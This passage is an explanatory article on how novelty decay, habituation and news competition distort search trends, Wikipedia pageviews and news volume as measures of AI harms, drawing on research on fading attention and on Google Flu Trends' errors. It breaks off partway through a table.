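# Novelty decay in public attention signals used to track AI harms

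## Attention signals and what it means for them to stay calibrated

An attention signal is a count or index of what people search for, read or report, used as a stand-in for something else. The signals are usually Google search trends, Wikipedia page views and the volume of news coverage. They are free, public and only a day or two behind events. Official records of harm from artificial intelligence (AI) take longer to appear, and for many kinds of harm there are none. This makes searches for "deepfake" (a realistic fake image, video or recording made with AI) an appealing rough gauge of how much damage deepfakes are doing.

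But attention also depends on how new a subject is. The first fraud with a cloned voice can make news around the world, while the thousandth may not make the local paper. Novelty decay is this fall in attention per unit of harm or use as a subject becomes familiar. If searches for an AI harm fall by half, the harm may have fallen, or only interest in it. Which of these is true depends partly on how each signal is produced.

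### The search index

Google Trends, Google's public tool for search data, does not give numbers of searches. It gives a score from 0 to 100, the search index. Google starts from a sample of all searches, because the full set would take too long to process. For each day, week or month it divides the searches for a query by all searches in the same place and period. Then it scales the resulting shares so that the highest one becomes 100:

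index = 100 × (share of searches at that time) ÷ (highest share in the chosen period)

An index that divides searches about a topic by all searches can fall even when the number of searches about that topic stays the same. Suppose 2,000 of 10 million searches in one month are about voice-cloning scams, and a year later 2,000 of 20 million are. The index has halved because people now search more for everything else.

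Scaling to the peak can do more damage. Suppose the query's share is 40, 50 and 60 per million searches in three successive months. The chart shows the 50% rise as 67, 83 and 100. In the fourth month a celebrity loses a fortune to such a scam, and the share jumps to 5,000 per million. Anyone who downloads the chart again now gets 1, 1, 1 and 100, and the earlier rise is no longer visible because the website rounds to whole numbers.

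A user can also rescale a Google Trends series by accident. The Google News Initiative's *Basics of Google Trends* shows that choosing a longer period or adding a second query for comparison can move the 100 to another point and change the other values. *Google Trends in Infodemiology and Infoveillance* (Mavragani and Ochoa, 2019), a guide to using search data for public health surveillance, lists the choice of period among the most common mistakes. It advises downloading one series that covers exactly the same period as the official data, instead of joining separate yearly ones.

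Google (2025) has since announced an API, at first as a limited test, that keeps values on the same scale across requests. It still gives no absolute numbers, and it reaches back only 1,800 days. A window ending in December 2026 begins around the start of 2022, so it includes the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. By the end of 2027, the window will no longer include the launch or the first wave of curiosity, which researchers would want as a baseline for measuring any decline.

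Rare queries are even harder to interpret. Google shows anything below an undisclosed threshold as 0 and adds small random fluctuations to protect privacy, so a rise in a rarely searched term may not reflect a real change in searches. Each download is also based on a sample, so the same request on two days can return different series. *The (mis)use of Google Trends data in the social sciences* (Hölzl, Keusch and Sajons, 2025), a review of how researchers use the tool, cites cases in which the two series trended in opposite directions. Google publishes no margin of error. Popular terms tend to give consistent results over five years or more, but searches for one AI scam in one small country probably do not.

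### Pageviews

Pageviews are simpler because they are absolute counts. Wikimedia's *Page views* defines a view as a request for a page that the servers answer successfully. A reader who opens an article ten times adds ten views, whereas Google excludes repeated searches by the same person within a short time.

In absolute counts, a spike does not change the other values in the series. Pew Research Center's *Wikipedia at 25* reports its largest one-day total for the article on the American activist Charlie Kirk, which drew nearly 15 million views on 10 September 2025, the day he was killed. The article had drawn 5.2 million views in total before that day. On a scale like Google's, however, which sets the peak at 100, those earlier days would add up to about 35 points, and almost every one of them would round to zero.

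The main difficulty is telling human views from bot views. Wikimedia separates human users from "spiders", which are self-identified crawlers, and from "automated" traffic, which it detects by rules of thumb. According to Pew Research Center, bots produced more than 88 billion views in 2025, and some bots pass for people. In May and June 2025, Wikimedia recorded an apparent surge of readers, much of it from Brazil. The German technology news site heise online reported that Wikimedia attributed much of the surge to bots after updating its detection system. Charts of human readership made before the update would therefore have been too high for those months.

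Wikimedia suggests comparing desktop with mobile views, because bot traffic often comes almost entirely through one of them. Even real requests can have odd causes. Wikipedia leaves its Cleopatra article out of its official rankings because Google's voice assistant used her as an example query.

Wikipedia views of a single subject can also be split across several titles. When a reader arrives through a redirect, an alternative title that forwards to the main article, the view is counted for the redirect and not for the main article. *Consider the Redirect* reports that redirects make up most article pages on English Wikipedia and draw millions of views a month. Renaming has a similar effect because the earlier counts stay under the old title, a problem that users have raised in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Pageviews API ignores moved pages*. In March and April 2020, the most-viewed page on English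 Wikipedia was "2019–20 coronavirus pandemic", with about 36 million views over the two months. The article is now called "COVID-19 pandemic", and a request for that title alone omits those views. For AI subjects, the vocabulary is new and editors often rename and merge articles, so the first months of a series, when novelty was highest, are the most likely to be missing.

Alibudbud (2023), in *Wikipedia page views for health research*, reviewed 29 studies and found two that did not name the pages whose views they counted. He recommends that authors also state whether their counts include crawlers and redirects.

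### Media volume

Media volume is the number of news articles about a subject, or their share of all news. These measures can move in opposite directions. If 300 of 100,000 articles mention AI fraud in one month and 450 of 200,000 do in a month a few years later, the count has risen by half while the share has fallen by a quarter.

GDELT, a project that monitors online news in dozens of languages, reports coverage as a share of all the news it monitors. *GDELT DOC 2.0 API Debuts* (GDELT Project, 2017) explains that total output varies so much over the day, at weekends and on holidays that raw counts would mostly follow the news cycle. Shares are also useful over longer periods because the number of sources in GDELT's event data has grown, and unevenly between countries, as *Package 'GDELTtools'* (Haptonstahl, Scherer and colleagues, 2023) points out.

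When an election or a war fills the news, every other subject's share of coverage falls, regardless of what is happening in that subject. The search index has the same weakness. GDELT's basic timeline also counts any article that contains the queried phrase, so a passing mention counts as much as a long investigation unless the user sets a minimum number of repetitions.

### A model of attention and harm

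A small equation helps to keep apart the things that can move a signal:

A = c × H + N

Here A is the attention signal in a given period, and it is the only one of the four quantities visible on the chart. H is the amount of harm in that period, such as the number of scams. The factor c is the attention each unit of harm draws, and N is the attention from news that involves no new harm, such as a film about deepfakes or a debate on a new law.

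A signal is calibrated when a given value corresponds to the same amount of harm at different times. In the equation, that means c stays constant and N stays small, or at least known. Novelty decay is a fall in c. The following figures show what it can do when N is zero:

| Period | Harm (H) | Attention per unit (c) | Signal (A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 0.5 | 100 |
| 3 | 400 | 0.25 | 100 |

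Harm has quadrupled and the signal has not moved. A reader of the chart would conclude that the problem was stable.

The same arithmetic applies to the search that fell by half, from 100 to 50. Harm may have halved while c held steady, stayed the same while c halved, or doubled while c fell to a quarter. It may also be that neither changed and a news story that had been adding 50 points ended. A longer or cleaner chart does not help, because one equation with three unknowns has no single solution. A ground-truth series that lies closer to the events, such as mandatory crash reports, does help, because someone can use it to estimate H separately and work out how c has changed.

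c can fall for reasons other than novelty decay. People change their search terms. In an example from Hölzl and colleagues, a chart of "coronavirus" alone would miss people who had switched to "covid". The mix of people who use Google also changes. Google altered its data collection in 2016 and again in January 2022, and has not explained how either change affects comparisons over time. Human views of Wikipedia fell by roughly 8 percent in 2025, which the Wikimedia Foundation attributes to generative AI and AI search summaries. Each of these can look exactly like novelty decay on a chart, but the remedies differ. Dividing by Wikipedia's total human traffic, for example, would correct for the last one but not for fading curiosity.

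### Level, direction and detection

A signal that isn't calibrated may still be useful if it has a weaker property, trend validity, which means that it rises when harm rises and falls when harm falls, even if the size of the movement is wrong. When N is zero, growth in harm raises the signal only if it outweighs the decline in c. If harm grows by 30 percent a year, c can shrink by up to about 23 percent a year before the signal stops rising (1.3 × 0.77 ≈ 1). In the table, harm doubles each time and c halves, so the signal stays flat and shows neither the direction nor the level of harm.

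Detection depends on an even weaker condition, that a sudden jump in the signal still marks a real event. If harm in the third period of the table briefly tripled from 400 to 1,200, with c at 0.25, the signal would rise from 100 to 300, an obvious jump. A signal can therefore be useless for judging whether there is more harm than two years ago and still be a decent alarm, because an alarm compares this week with last week, and c has little time to change in between.

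The alarm can also go off when harm hasn't increased. A popular film that adds 200 points to N produces the same jump to 300, so someone has to check what people were searching for or reading about. If c falls far enough, the alarm misses real events. At c = 0.05, the same tripling of harm adds only 40 points, which will go unnoticed if N ordinarily swings by 50 from week to week.

### Incidents, misuse and adoption

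H has stood for harm so far, but people use attention signals to measure at least three things: AI incidents, misuse and adoption. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system led to actual harm, and an AI hazard as one that could have led to harm. Misuse is deliberate, and much of it never becomes a known incident, since a fraudster may place hundreds of calls in a cloned voice before one victim complains. Adoption is any use of a system. Most use harms nobody, but it creates exposure, the amount of contact that gives harm a chance to occur.

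Adoption, incidents and misuse need not move together. If people hold ten times as many conversations with a chatbot while the rate of harmful errors per conversation falls by nine tenths, adoption rises sharply but the number of incidents stays the same. Searches for the chatbot's name may meanwhile fall because regular users open the app directly. The search index would then misrepresent both adoption and incidents, by different amounts and for different reasons, so each target needs its own c and its own test. The AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) both draw on news reports to record incidents, and AIM also records hazards, but neither is a count of misuse.

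Searches are especially hard to assign to a target because the data don't show why people searched. A search for a deepfake app may come from a victim, an offender, a worried parent or a journalist. Google cautions that a spike means only that many users seem to be searching "for some unspecified reason".

### How rarely researchers test the signal

Even so, most researchers who use search data as a measure do not check it against anything else. Hölzl and colleagues reviewed 360 social science studies that used Google Trends up to the end of 2021. Only 35 percent ran any check that their search terms measured what they were supposed to measure, and 21 percent compared the results with another measure of the same thing. The share with any check was 44 percent in 2014 and 33 percent in 2021. Only 7 percent downloaded more than one sample to see whether the numbers were stable. Four of the 360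 studies addressed every problem on the reviewers' list, and peer-reviewed studies did no better than the rest.

Among studies that used searches to measure public interest, 22 percent ran a validity check, compared with about half of those that used searches to measure attitudes or behaviour. The lower rate is easier to excuse because a search is at least close to a direct measure of interest. Public interest in deepfakes is a legitimate subject, and in a study of it, novelty decay is a finding rather than an error. The problem arises when someone reads a chart that is valid for interest as a chart of harm.

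Checks can catch search terms that don't track public concern. In work from 2013 and 2014 that the reviewers cite as an example, Mellon compared search series with answers to a Gallup poll question about the country's most important problem. Carefully chosen terms tracked public concern about immigration, terrorism and the economy, but many others that had looked just as plausible did not. Even when a signal passes, the test estimates c only for the years it covers, and c may be different in later years. Google Flu Trends, Google's service for estimating flu from searches, later overshot the official figures.

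## How public interest fades after an event and across repeated events

Public interest can decline in two ways that are easy to confuse on a chart. Fading is the loss of interest in one event over the following hours or weeks. Habituation is a decline in interest from one event to the next. Fading happens even when c, the attention per unit of harm, stays constant, but habituation lowers c and so produces novelty decay. Researchers have measured fading many times but habituation rarely, and people often cite evidence of one as proof of the other.

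### A model of a fading news story

In *Novelty and Collective Attention*, Wu and Huberman (2007) studied Digg, a website where about a million users voted for news stories. A story that quickly collected enough votes moved to the front page. Wu and Huberman tracked the votes for 1,110 front-page stories minute by minute.

Their model starts with growth by word of mouth. Suppose N people know a story, and in each minute they pass it on to a further fraction X, which varies at random around some average. The audience then grows like money at compound interest, without limit. To slow it down, Wu and Huberman multiply X by a novelty factor r, which starts at 1 and falls towards 0:

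N(t) = (1 + r(t) × X(t)) × N(t − 1)

If a story has 1,000 votes and X is 5 percent, it gains 50 votes in the next minute when r is 1, and 5 votes when r is 0.1.

Taking logarithms turns this chain of multiplications into a sum of many small random terms, and such sums tend towards a bell curve. The logarithm of a story's votes should therefore follow a bell curve, which means many stories get a middling number of votes and a few get an enormous number. The final votes for nearly 30,000 popular stories from 2006 fit this pattern well. Wu and Huberman also found that the mean and variance of the logarithmic growth rose together linearly, which they take as further support. This support is weaker than it looks because the variance of r × X depends on r squared, not on r as in their derivation.

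They then estimated r directly, by dividing the average logarithmic growth in each minute by the growth in the first minute. The result was close to

r(t) ≈ e^(−0.4 × t^0.4)

with t in minutes. This is a stretched exponential. An ordinary exponential loses the same fraction in every equal interval, whereas this curve drops steeply at first and then more and more slowly. By the formula, r is down to 37 percent after ten minutes, 13 percent after an hour and 4 percent after three hours. (The measured value at three hours was a little lower, under 3 percent.)

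Wu and Huberman give a half-life of 69 minutes, which is the time it takes for half of the total area under the novelty curve to accumulate. The novelty factor itself halves in about four minutes, and by 69 minutes it is down to 11 percent of its initial value. The total area is about 33, so a story's entire growth on the front page equals what it would have achieved in 33 minutes at its starting rate.

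The novelty factor, r, also reflects how visible a story is. Stories usually stayed on the front page for one to two hours, and votes slow once a story is harder to find. Wu and Huberman mention both causes, but r does not separate them. In *The Hidden Geometry of Attention Diffusion* (2015), Wang, Wu and colleagues again found a stretched exponential, with an exponent of 0.35, in 3,553 other Digg stories. They explained it entirely by position, because newer stories push older ones further from where users start browsing. They also found that political stories faded fastest and health stories slowest.

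### Other sites, other curves

Comments on news articles fade more slowly. In *Simple regularities in the dynamics of online news impact*, Medo, Mariani and Lü (2020) examined comments on the BBC's sport pages and in the New York Times. For the most-commented tenth of articles, the rate of new comments fell exponentially, as e^(−t/Θ), with a time constant Θ of 305 minutes for the BBC and 230 minutes for the New York Times. The rate therefore halved about every three and a half hours at the BBC and in a little over two and a half hours at the New York Times.

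The fitted formulas give these values:

| Time elapsed | Digg novelty factor | BBC comment rate | New York Times comment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 37% | 97% | 96% |
| 1 hour | 13% | 82% | 77% |
| 3 hours | 4% | 55% | 46% |
| 6 hours | 1.5% | 31% | 21% |
| 10 hours | 0.6% | 14% | 7% |

The columns measure slightly different things. The Digg factor scales a story's growth relative to the votes it already has, while the other two columns track the number of new comments. Comments in the New York Times also rose for about the first hour before declining, and the simple formula does not account for that rise.

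The time of day strongly affects how fast interest appears to fade. BBC articles published in the late evening faded with a time constant of only 74 minutes during the night. Medo and colleagues found that readers going to bed could account for almost all of the difference. Activity on the whole site was falling with a time constant of 97 minutes, and combining that with the normal daytime fading gives 73 minutes. Without this correction, readers would seem to lose interest in evening articles four times as fast as in daytime ones.

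*Fifteen Minutes of Fame*, by Dezső, Almaas and colleagues, tracked visits to 3,908 items on a Hungarian news portal over a month in 2002. On average, 28 percent of an item's visits came on the first day and 7 percent on the second, but the decline then kept slowing, following a power law, and a considerable number of visits came much later. The decline slowed because users visit in bursts and then stay away for days, so an old item is still new to them when they return. If people visited at regular rates and read each item once, the number who had not yet read it would fall exponentially. In a simulation, varying the chance that a visitor would read an item from 30 to 100 percent did not change the power law's exponent, so how interesting an item was did not affect how quickly its visits declined.

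### Severity and duration

In *Dynamics and Biases of Online Attention*, García-Gavilanes, Tsvetkova and Yasseri (2016) tested whether people stay interested in more serious events for longer. They used Wikipedia articles about air crashes, 206 in English and 80 in Spanish. They tracked each article's daily views for 50 days after the peak and divided them by Wikipedia's total traffic. They then fitted three connected straight lines to the results on a logarithmic scale, each with its own rate of decline. The first break between lines usually came after 3 to 10 days.

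The number of deaths, which ranged from 0 to 298, did not correlate significantly with the speed of the first decline or the date of the first break. The height of the peak depended partly on deaths. Across all crashes in the English edition, deaths alone explained about 22 percent of the variation in peak views. The relationship was absent below about 40 deaths and strong above that (a correlation of 0.71). For the same number of deaths, a crash of a North American airline drew almost 50 times as much attention as a crash of an African airline.

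Igarashi, Okada and colleagues (2022), in *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point*, extended the comparison to earthquakes, deaths of notable people, mass murders and terrorist attacks. They described views as a share of the peak by adding two curves:

S(t) = C₁ × e^(−βt) + C₂ × t^(−α)

The exponential part represents people with a passing interest, and the power-law part represents people whose interest lasts. With β around 0.4 per day, the exponential part shrinks by a third every day and has nearly disappeared after ten days. With α around 0.3, the power-law part only halves between day 10 and day 100. Based on the medians, the power-law part became larger than the exponential part 10 to 11 days after the peak in all five categories.

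That regularity is striking, but the model assumes the two groups of readers, and it fits only slightly better than rival formulas. For notable deaths and mass murders, a formula with a single power law and a constant fit marginally better. Igarashi and colleagues also left out events whose views peaked below 1,000 or peaked five or more days after the event. The timing rule would exclude many AI harms, because a victim may discover a fake image or a wrong automated decision months after it was made.

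The slow part of the decay isn't a simple measure of severity either. Interest in earthquakes faded faster in the long run (α = 0.48) than interest in dead celebrities and other notable people (0.22), though earthquakes do far more damage. The authors suspect that α is related to an event's impact on society but call this speculative.

If interest in one AI incident lasts two weeks and interest in another lasts only one, the first did not necessarily do more harm. Suppose duration is the number of days on which views stay above some threshold. If views decay exponentially at rate β, duration is ln(peak ÷ threshold) ÷ β. At β = 0.4, a peak ten times as high adds fewer than six days. Duration measured this way rises with the logarithm of the peak, and the peak was unrelated to deaths for most crashes. New developments can also prolong interest. García-Gavilanes and colleagues found that their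 curves fitted badly when, for example, investigators recovered a black box soon after the crash. A long lawsuit over an AI system would also prolong interest, whether the system had hurt one person or thousands.

### Why a fading story does not prove habituation

After a gunman killed 58 people in Las Vegas in October 2017, the shooting's share of all sentences spoken on US cable news fell from 1.3 percent to 0.31 percent in five days. Pacific Standard's *Dissecting America's Muted Response to Mass Shootings* cites this as evidence of "disaster fatigue". But coverage of nearly every news story falls steeply within a week, even when the event is the first of its kind. The article also reports that coverage of the earlier shooting at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando fell from 1.9 percent to 0.6 percent in the same number of days. Comparing the starting values comes closer to testing for habituation,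 and the later attack started lower despite being deadlier. Still, this compares only two events, and other news may have reduced coverage of either one.

Total attention can rise or fall across repeated events even if interest fades at the same rate after each one. When interest decays exponentially, the total attention an event draws is its peak divided by the decay rate. An incident that peaks at 1,000 views a day and decays at 0.4 per day therefore draws about 2,500 views. If the number of such incidents rises from one a month to ten, monthly views rise from about 2,500 to 25,000, although each story fades as fast as before. If successive incidents instead peak at 1,000, 500 and 250 views a day and all decay at 0.4 per day, the third draws three quarters less attention than the first, but a researcher who compared only the decay rates would find no change.

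A change in how fast attention fades is weak evidence of a change in public interest. *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention*, a study of the most-used Twitter hashtags, found that over the years their use rose and fell more steeply and peaks became more frequent. In the simulations of *Junk News Bubbles* (2020), every item had a shorter lifetime when the platform more strongly boosted whatever was already trending. If stories about AI fraud fade faster in 2026 than they did in 2023, the cause may be the pace of the platform rather than a loss of interest in fraud.

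### The issue-attention cycle

The classic account of how the public tires of a whole subject comes from the American political scientist Anthony Downs. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that public attention to most domestic problems depends less on real conditions than on a cycle of rising interest and then boredom. He divided the cycle into five stages:

1. **Before discovery.** The problem exists, and is often at its worst, but only experts and interest groups worry about it.
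2. **Alarmed discovery.** A dramatic series of events makes the public aware of the problem, and people are confident that society can solve it quickly.
3. **Realising the cost.** People learn that a solution would be expensive and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
4. **Gradual decline.** Some people get discouraged, some avoid the thought and some are bored, while a newer issue enters its own stage of discovery.
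5. **After the peak.** The issue draws less attention, with occasional revivals, but the agencies and programmes created in the meantime usually survive.

Downs thought a problem was likely to go through the cycle if it harmed a minority, arose from arrangements that benefited a majority or a powerful group, and was not, or was no longer, exciting in itself. Several AI harms seem to meet these conditions. Most people have never been victims of deepfakes, for instance, and many enjoy the tools that make them.

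Downs thought that problems that had been through the cycle almost always kept a higher average level of attention than undiscovered ones. On this account, c, the attention per unit of harm, starts near zero, jumps at discovery and then settles somewhere in between. An analyst who takes the first wave of alarm as the baseline will therefore find that c has fallen, but may find that it has risen if the baseline is a few years earlier, and both findings would be correct.

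Downs based all this on his own impressions. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) examined 2,071 cases in which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation between 1933 and 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In five areas with enough years on both sides of the peak, including defence, welfare and education, activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak than before it. That agrees with Downs's claim about the aftermath, but government agencies are slow to close and are at best an indirect measure of public interest. The reasons for such cycles remained uncertain for a long time, and Nisbet (2006), who examined 25 years of news coverage of plant biotechnology, noted that little research had tested the social mechanisms behind them.

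### Habituation, measured

The best measurement of habituation comes from tweets about the weather. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) combined 2.18 billion US tweets from 2014 to 2016 with local temperature records and counted the weather tweets in each county each week. They then tested whether an unusual temperature drew fewer of these tweets where people had recently experienced similar temperatures, controlling for rain, cloud, humidity and the number of Twitter users.

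In the cold season, a week 3 °C below the 1980s average drew extra comment at first, but the estimated effect was gone once a county had had such cold for more than five years in a row. Comment on hot, humid weeks declined even faster, though those estimates are less precise.

To test whether people had got used to the cold and no longer suffered from it, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of tweets that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made these tweets more negative, and the effect was as strong after five to ten years of exposure as at the beginning, even though people had stopped remarking on the weather. Low mood is a mild harm, and tweets measure it imperfectly, but the mood data come from the same places and weeks as the comments, so the comparison is unusually direct.

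People seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier. If interest in AI harms worked the same way, attention would depend on how much the harm had changed rather than on its level. For example, if a harm grew by 10 units a year and people compared it with its level four years earlier, the gap would always be 40, so attention would stay flat while the harm kept growing. If the harm then stayed at its peak, attention would fall to zero within four years.

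Repeated events do not always reduce interest, however. *Terrorist attacks sharpen the binary perception of "Us" vs. "Them"* tracked Wikipedia views for 15 attacks and found that a new attack could send readers back to articles about earlier ones. The 2017 Manchester bombing strongly revived interest in a 2016 attack in Magnanville, France, but attacks in Stockholm and St Petersburg had no such effect. Analysts who count only views of the newest article will miss this part of the response and may mistake a spread of readers across more pages for habituation.

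### Rival explanations

When attention per event does fall, boredom is one of several possible causes. The most popular alternative is competition from other news. TheWrap's *Mass Shootings and Media* attributes the shrinking coverage of American school shootings to both numbness and a news cycle crowded with stories about Donald Trump, but has no means of measuring how much each contributed. The simulations in *An individual-based model of collective attention* (2009) give some support to the crowding explanation, since average attention per item fell as more news arrived.

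Medo and Rozanova (2026), in *Measuring the impact of hits*, directly tested whether hugely popular new articles draw attention away from existing ones, and found little effect. They compared how fast comments on existing articles dwindled when such an article appeared and when nothing new did. On the BBC's sport pages the difference was about 2 percent and not statistically significant. The result was similar for 56,000 posts in Reddit's world news forum, except that comments on other posts briefly fell to about 60 percent of their usual rate when a hugely popular post peaked. Readers seem to respond to big news mostly by spending more time on news.

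These results describe readers on single websites over minutes and hours. A television bulletin has a fixed length, so its editors have to leave out some stories.

Events of the same kind can also crowd each other out. *Attention dynamics on the Chinese social media Sina Weibo* examined COVID-19 hashtags on the site's popular-search list in early 2020. As their number grew, the average hashtag reached a lower rank, and from late January it also stayed on the list for less time. The list has a limited number of places, so attention per hashtag could fall even while public interest in the pandemic was high.

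Another explanation is that people have already learned about the technology. Someone who looks up "deepfake" once has little reason to do so again, however much the next case upsets them. Searches and pageviews for the general term would then decline as fewer people remain who don't know it, just as interest in a news item declines as fewer readers remain who haven't seen it. This affects news volume less, since newspapers can report a new case without explaining the technology.

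Finally, the harm itself may have fallen, in which case the signal is working as it should.

To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to compare the attention per event for similarly severe events at different times, using a record of events that does not depend on attention. If harm has fallen, the record contains fewer events, and each draws as much attention as before. If other news is drawing attention away, unrelated subjects lose attention when this one does, and attention per event recovers in quiet weeks. Under saturation, searches for the general term decline while searches about each new case hold up, and the term stays popular in countries where it is new. Habituation is the most likely explanation if equally severe events draw less and less attention even in quiet weeks, in raw counts as well as shares, and the people affected report as much harm as ever. Moore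 and colleagues could come close to this design because weather stations record the temperature whether or not anyone tweets about it.

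## What disease surveillance learned from searches and pageviews

Epidemiologists have tested attention signals more thoroughly than anyone else because they can check them against case counts. Their term for tracking disease through searches, posts and pageviews is infoveillance. In the equation A = c × H + N, clinics and hospitals provide a separate estimate of H, so researchers can see whether c, the attention per case, stays constant.

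The usual ground-truth series for flu in the United States comes from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Each week, clinics around the country report the share of patient visits for influenza-like illness, roughly a fever with a cough or sore throat. This measures symptoms and does not necessarily follow infections with the influenza virus, as Ortiz, Zhou and colleagues (2011) point out in *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States*. The figures also arrive one to two weeks late, and Google set out to fill that gap.

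### How Google estimated flu from searches

Google launched Google Flu Trends in November 2008. Its engineers had calculated the weekly share of all US searches since 2003 for each of the 50 million most common queries. They compared every query separately with the CDC's flu figures in nine regions and ranked the queries by how closely they matched. Adding together the top 45 gave the best fit.

The final model was a single equation:

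ln(I ÷ (1 − I)) = β + α × ln(Q ÷ (1 − Q))

Here I is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, and Q is the share of searches that use one of the 45 queries. The logarithms keep the estimate between 0 and 100 percent. When both shares are small, I is roughly proportional to Q raised to the power α, so if α is 1, twice as many searches mean twice as much illness. Google estimated α and β from data up to March 2007 and applied them to later weeks, on the assumption that the relationship between searches and illness would stay the same.

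The engineers tested their estimates on 42 weeks of data they had held back, and the correlation with the CDC's figures averaged 0.97 across the nine regions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because flu comes every winter and any query that is popular every winter will match it fairly well. The 50 million candidate queries were bound to include many of these, and "high school basketball", for example, ranked in the top 100. The engineers also warned that in a pandemic, worried but healthy people might search for flu and push the estimates too high.

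### Too low in 2009, far too high in 2012–13

Google Flu Trends' first serious error was an underestimate. It barely registered H1N1, or "swine flu", a new flu virus that reached the US in the spring of 2009. In *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013) measured each outbreak by adding up how far visits for flu-like illness exceeded the seasonal baseline each week. For that spring, the total from Google's estimates was 3 percent of the total from the CDC's data. In New York City, flu-like illness peaked at 14.3 percent of emergency department visits, while Google's estimate for the state peaked at 1.4 percent.

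During the flu pandemic, people were still interested in flu but searched for different things. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a study by Google and CDC staff, found that 48 percent of the search volume in the model concerned complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia. Those searches were much rarer during the pandemic than expected from the official figures, while searches for "symptoms of flu" kept following the CDC's figures closely. "Swine flu" was also a popular query, but Google left such terms out because they had no track record in earlier seasons.

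Part of the gap may have come from the CDC's figure. Cook and colleagues cite evidence that in the first weeks people went to the doctor with milder symptoms than usual, which would raise that figure without any extra infections.

Google rebuilt the model that September with about 160 queries, most of them directly about flu and its symptoms. For the first wave of the pandemic, the new model's estimates had a correlation of 0.945 with the CDC's figures, compared with 0.29 for the original model. However, the engineers had used data from that wave to build the new model, and the calculation leaves out the two weeks with the heaviest news coverage. It is fairer to test a model on weeks that were not used to build it. Olson and colleagues found that the original model explained 91 percent of the variation in the national figures during the years used for fitting and 64 percent afterwards. For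 New York, the share fell from 89 percent to 3 percent.

The error that made Google Flu Trends famous came in the winter of 2012–13. The rebuilt model put the peak at 10.6 percent of doctor visits, when the CDC recorded 6.1 percent, and it placed the peak three weeks late. Olson and colleagues' national figures show how far the relationship had moved:

| Outbreak | Model in use | CDC excess | Google excess | Google ÷ CDC |
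|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 | Original | 10.3 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Autumn 2009 | Rebuilt | 59.2 | 43.8 | 0.74 |
| Winter 2012–13 | Rebuilt | 27.3 | 73.2 | 2.68 |

(The excess is in percentage points, summed over the weeks of each outbreak.)

The last two rows come from the same model, whose estimate per unit of recorded illness rose about 3.6-fold in three years. Novelty decay would have made that ratio fall, so the best-known failure of an attention signal is an example of the opposite problem. The model still explained 90 percent of the weekly variation within the 2012–13 season, so checking only the correlation between its estimates and recorded illness would not have revealed the error.

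The usual explanation is that the press heavily covered a worse-than-average season, which led healthy people to look up flu. *Social media*, a review of tools for outbreak surveillance, lists this as a cause, along with searches by people who had other illnesses with similar symptoms. In terms of the equation, N rose and the model counted the increase as illness.

In *The Parable of Google Flu* (*Science*, 2014), David Lazer and colleagues accepted that news may have contributed but doubted that it was the main cause. Google's estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, and no single scare lasts that long. They suspected Google's own changes to its search service, such as suggesting related searches, which would produce more flu queries from the same number of sick people. They also criticised picking a few dozen queries out of 50 million to match so few data points.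 If they were right, the inflation came partly from a rise in c and not only from a rise in N.

In the autumn of 2013, Google changed its flu model to damp spikes in searches that seemed to come from news coverage. Damping can help with a sudden scare, but it does little about slow drift in either direction, and it could hide a real outbreak, which also makes the news. Google revised the model once more in 2014 and stopped publishing estimates in August 2015. From March 2007 until then, its estimates were off by an average of 0.38 percentage points, while repeating the latest available official figure would have been off by 0.20. Later flu models combine searches with recent official data and are refitted regularly. *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, by Yang, Santillana and Kou, describes one such model.

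Google Flu Trends was much better at detecting shifts in flu activity than its reputation suggests. In *Evaluating Google, Twitter, and Wikipedia as Tools for Influenza Surveillance*, Sharpe, Hopkins and colleagues (2016) looked for change points, the weeks in which a series shifts to a new level, in three flu seasons from 2012 to 2015. Of the 13 change points in Google's series, 11 fell within a week of one in the CDC's data, and the other two were false alarms. Even in the first season, when Google's estimates were badly wrong, all three of its change points matched the CDC's, although it missed the CDC's first change point of that winter. The comparison favours Google because its engineers had fitted the model to the CDC's data. The analysis was also retrospective, and its method of finding change points cannot run in real time.

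### Whether Wikipedia withstands the news

Some researchers hoped that Wikipedia would be less sensitive to news than search. McIver and Brownstein (2014), in *Wikipedia Usage Estimates Prevalence of Influenza-Like Illness in the United States*, built a flu model from daily views of about 30 articles, including "Influenza", "Fever" and "Tamiflu". Over 294 weeks from December 2007 to August 2013, its estimates differed from the CDC's by an average of 0.27 percentage points, compared with 0.42 for Google Flu Trends. Flu-like illness made up 1.4 percent of outpatient visits in the median week, so the model's average error was about a fifth of a typical value. The model's largest error was 2.4 points, compared with 6.0 for Google. But Google estimated the height of the peak more accurately in four of six seasons.

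McIver and Brownstein said that their model performed well even during heavy news coverage of flu. They refitted it without the first weeks of the 2009 pandemic and without the 2012–13 season, and the fit hardly improved, which suggests that those periods had not been distorting it. In the four pandemic weeks with the biggest spikes in views, the average error was 0.48 points, which was higher than usual but far from a collapse in accuracy.

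The comparison isn't quite fair, because Google had to estimate each week as it came, while McIver and Brownstein fitted their model to a period that was already over. They also included a separate term for each year and each month. The month terms produce a winter peak regardless of Wikipedia views. The year terms matter more here because they let the same number of views correspond to a different level of illness each year. If readers were losing interest in flu, these terms would correct for it, but nobody can know the right correction for the current year until official figures arrive. Also, only 41 percent of English Wikipedia's views came from the US, and some of the other readers were in a different flu season.

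Sharpe and colleagues expected Wikipedia to do best in their comparison, on the strength of McIver and Brownstein's result. It did worst: only 4 of its 10 change points matched one in the CDC's data. They used only the "Influenza" article, which may have put Wikipedia at a disadvantage. Their averages also give a rare look at attention per case across several years:

| Flu season | Flu-like visits per week | Views of "Influenza" per week | Views per visit |
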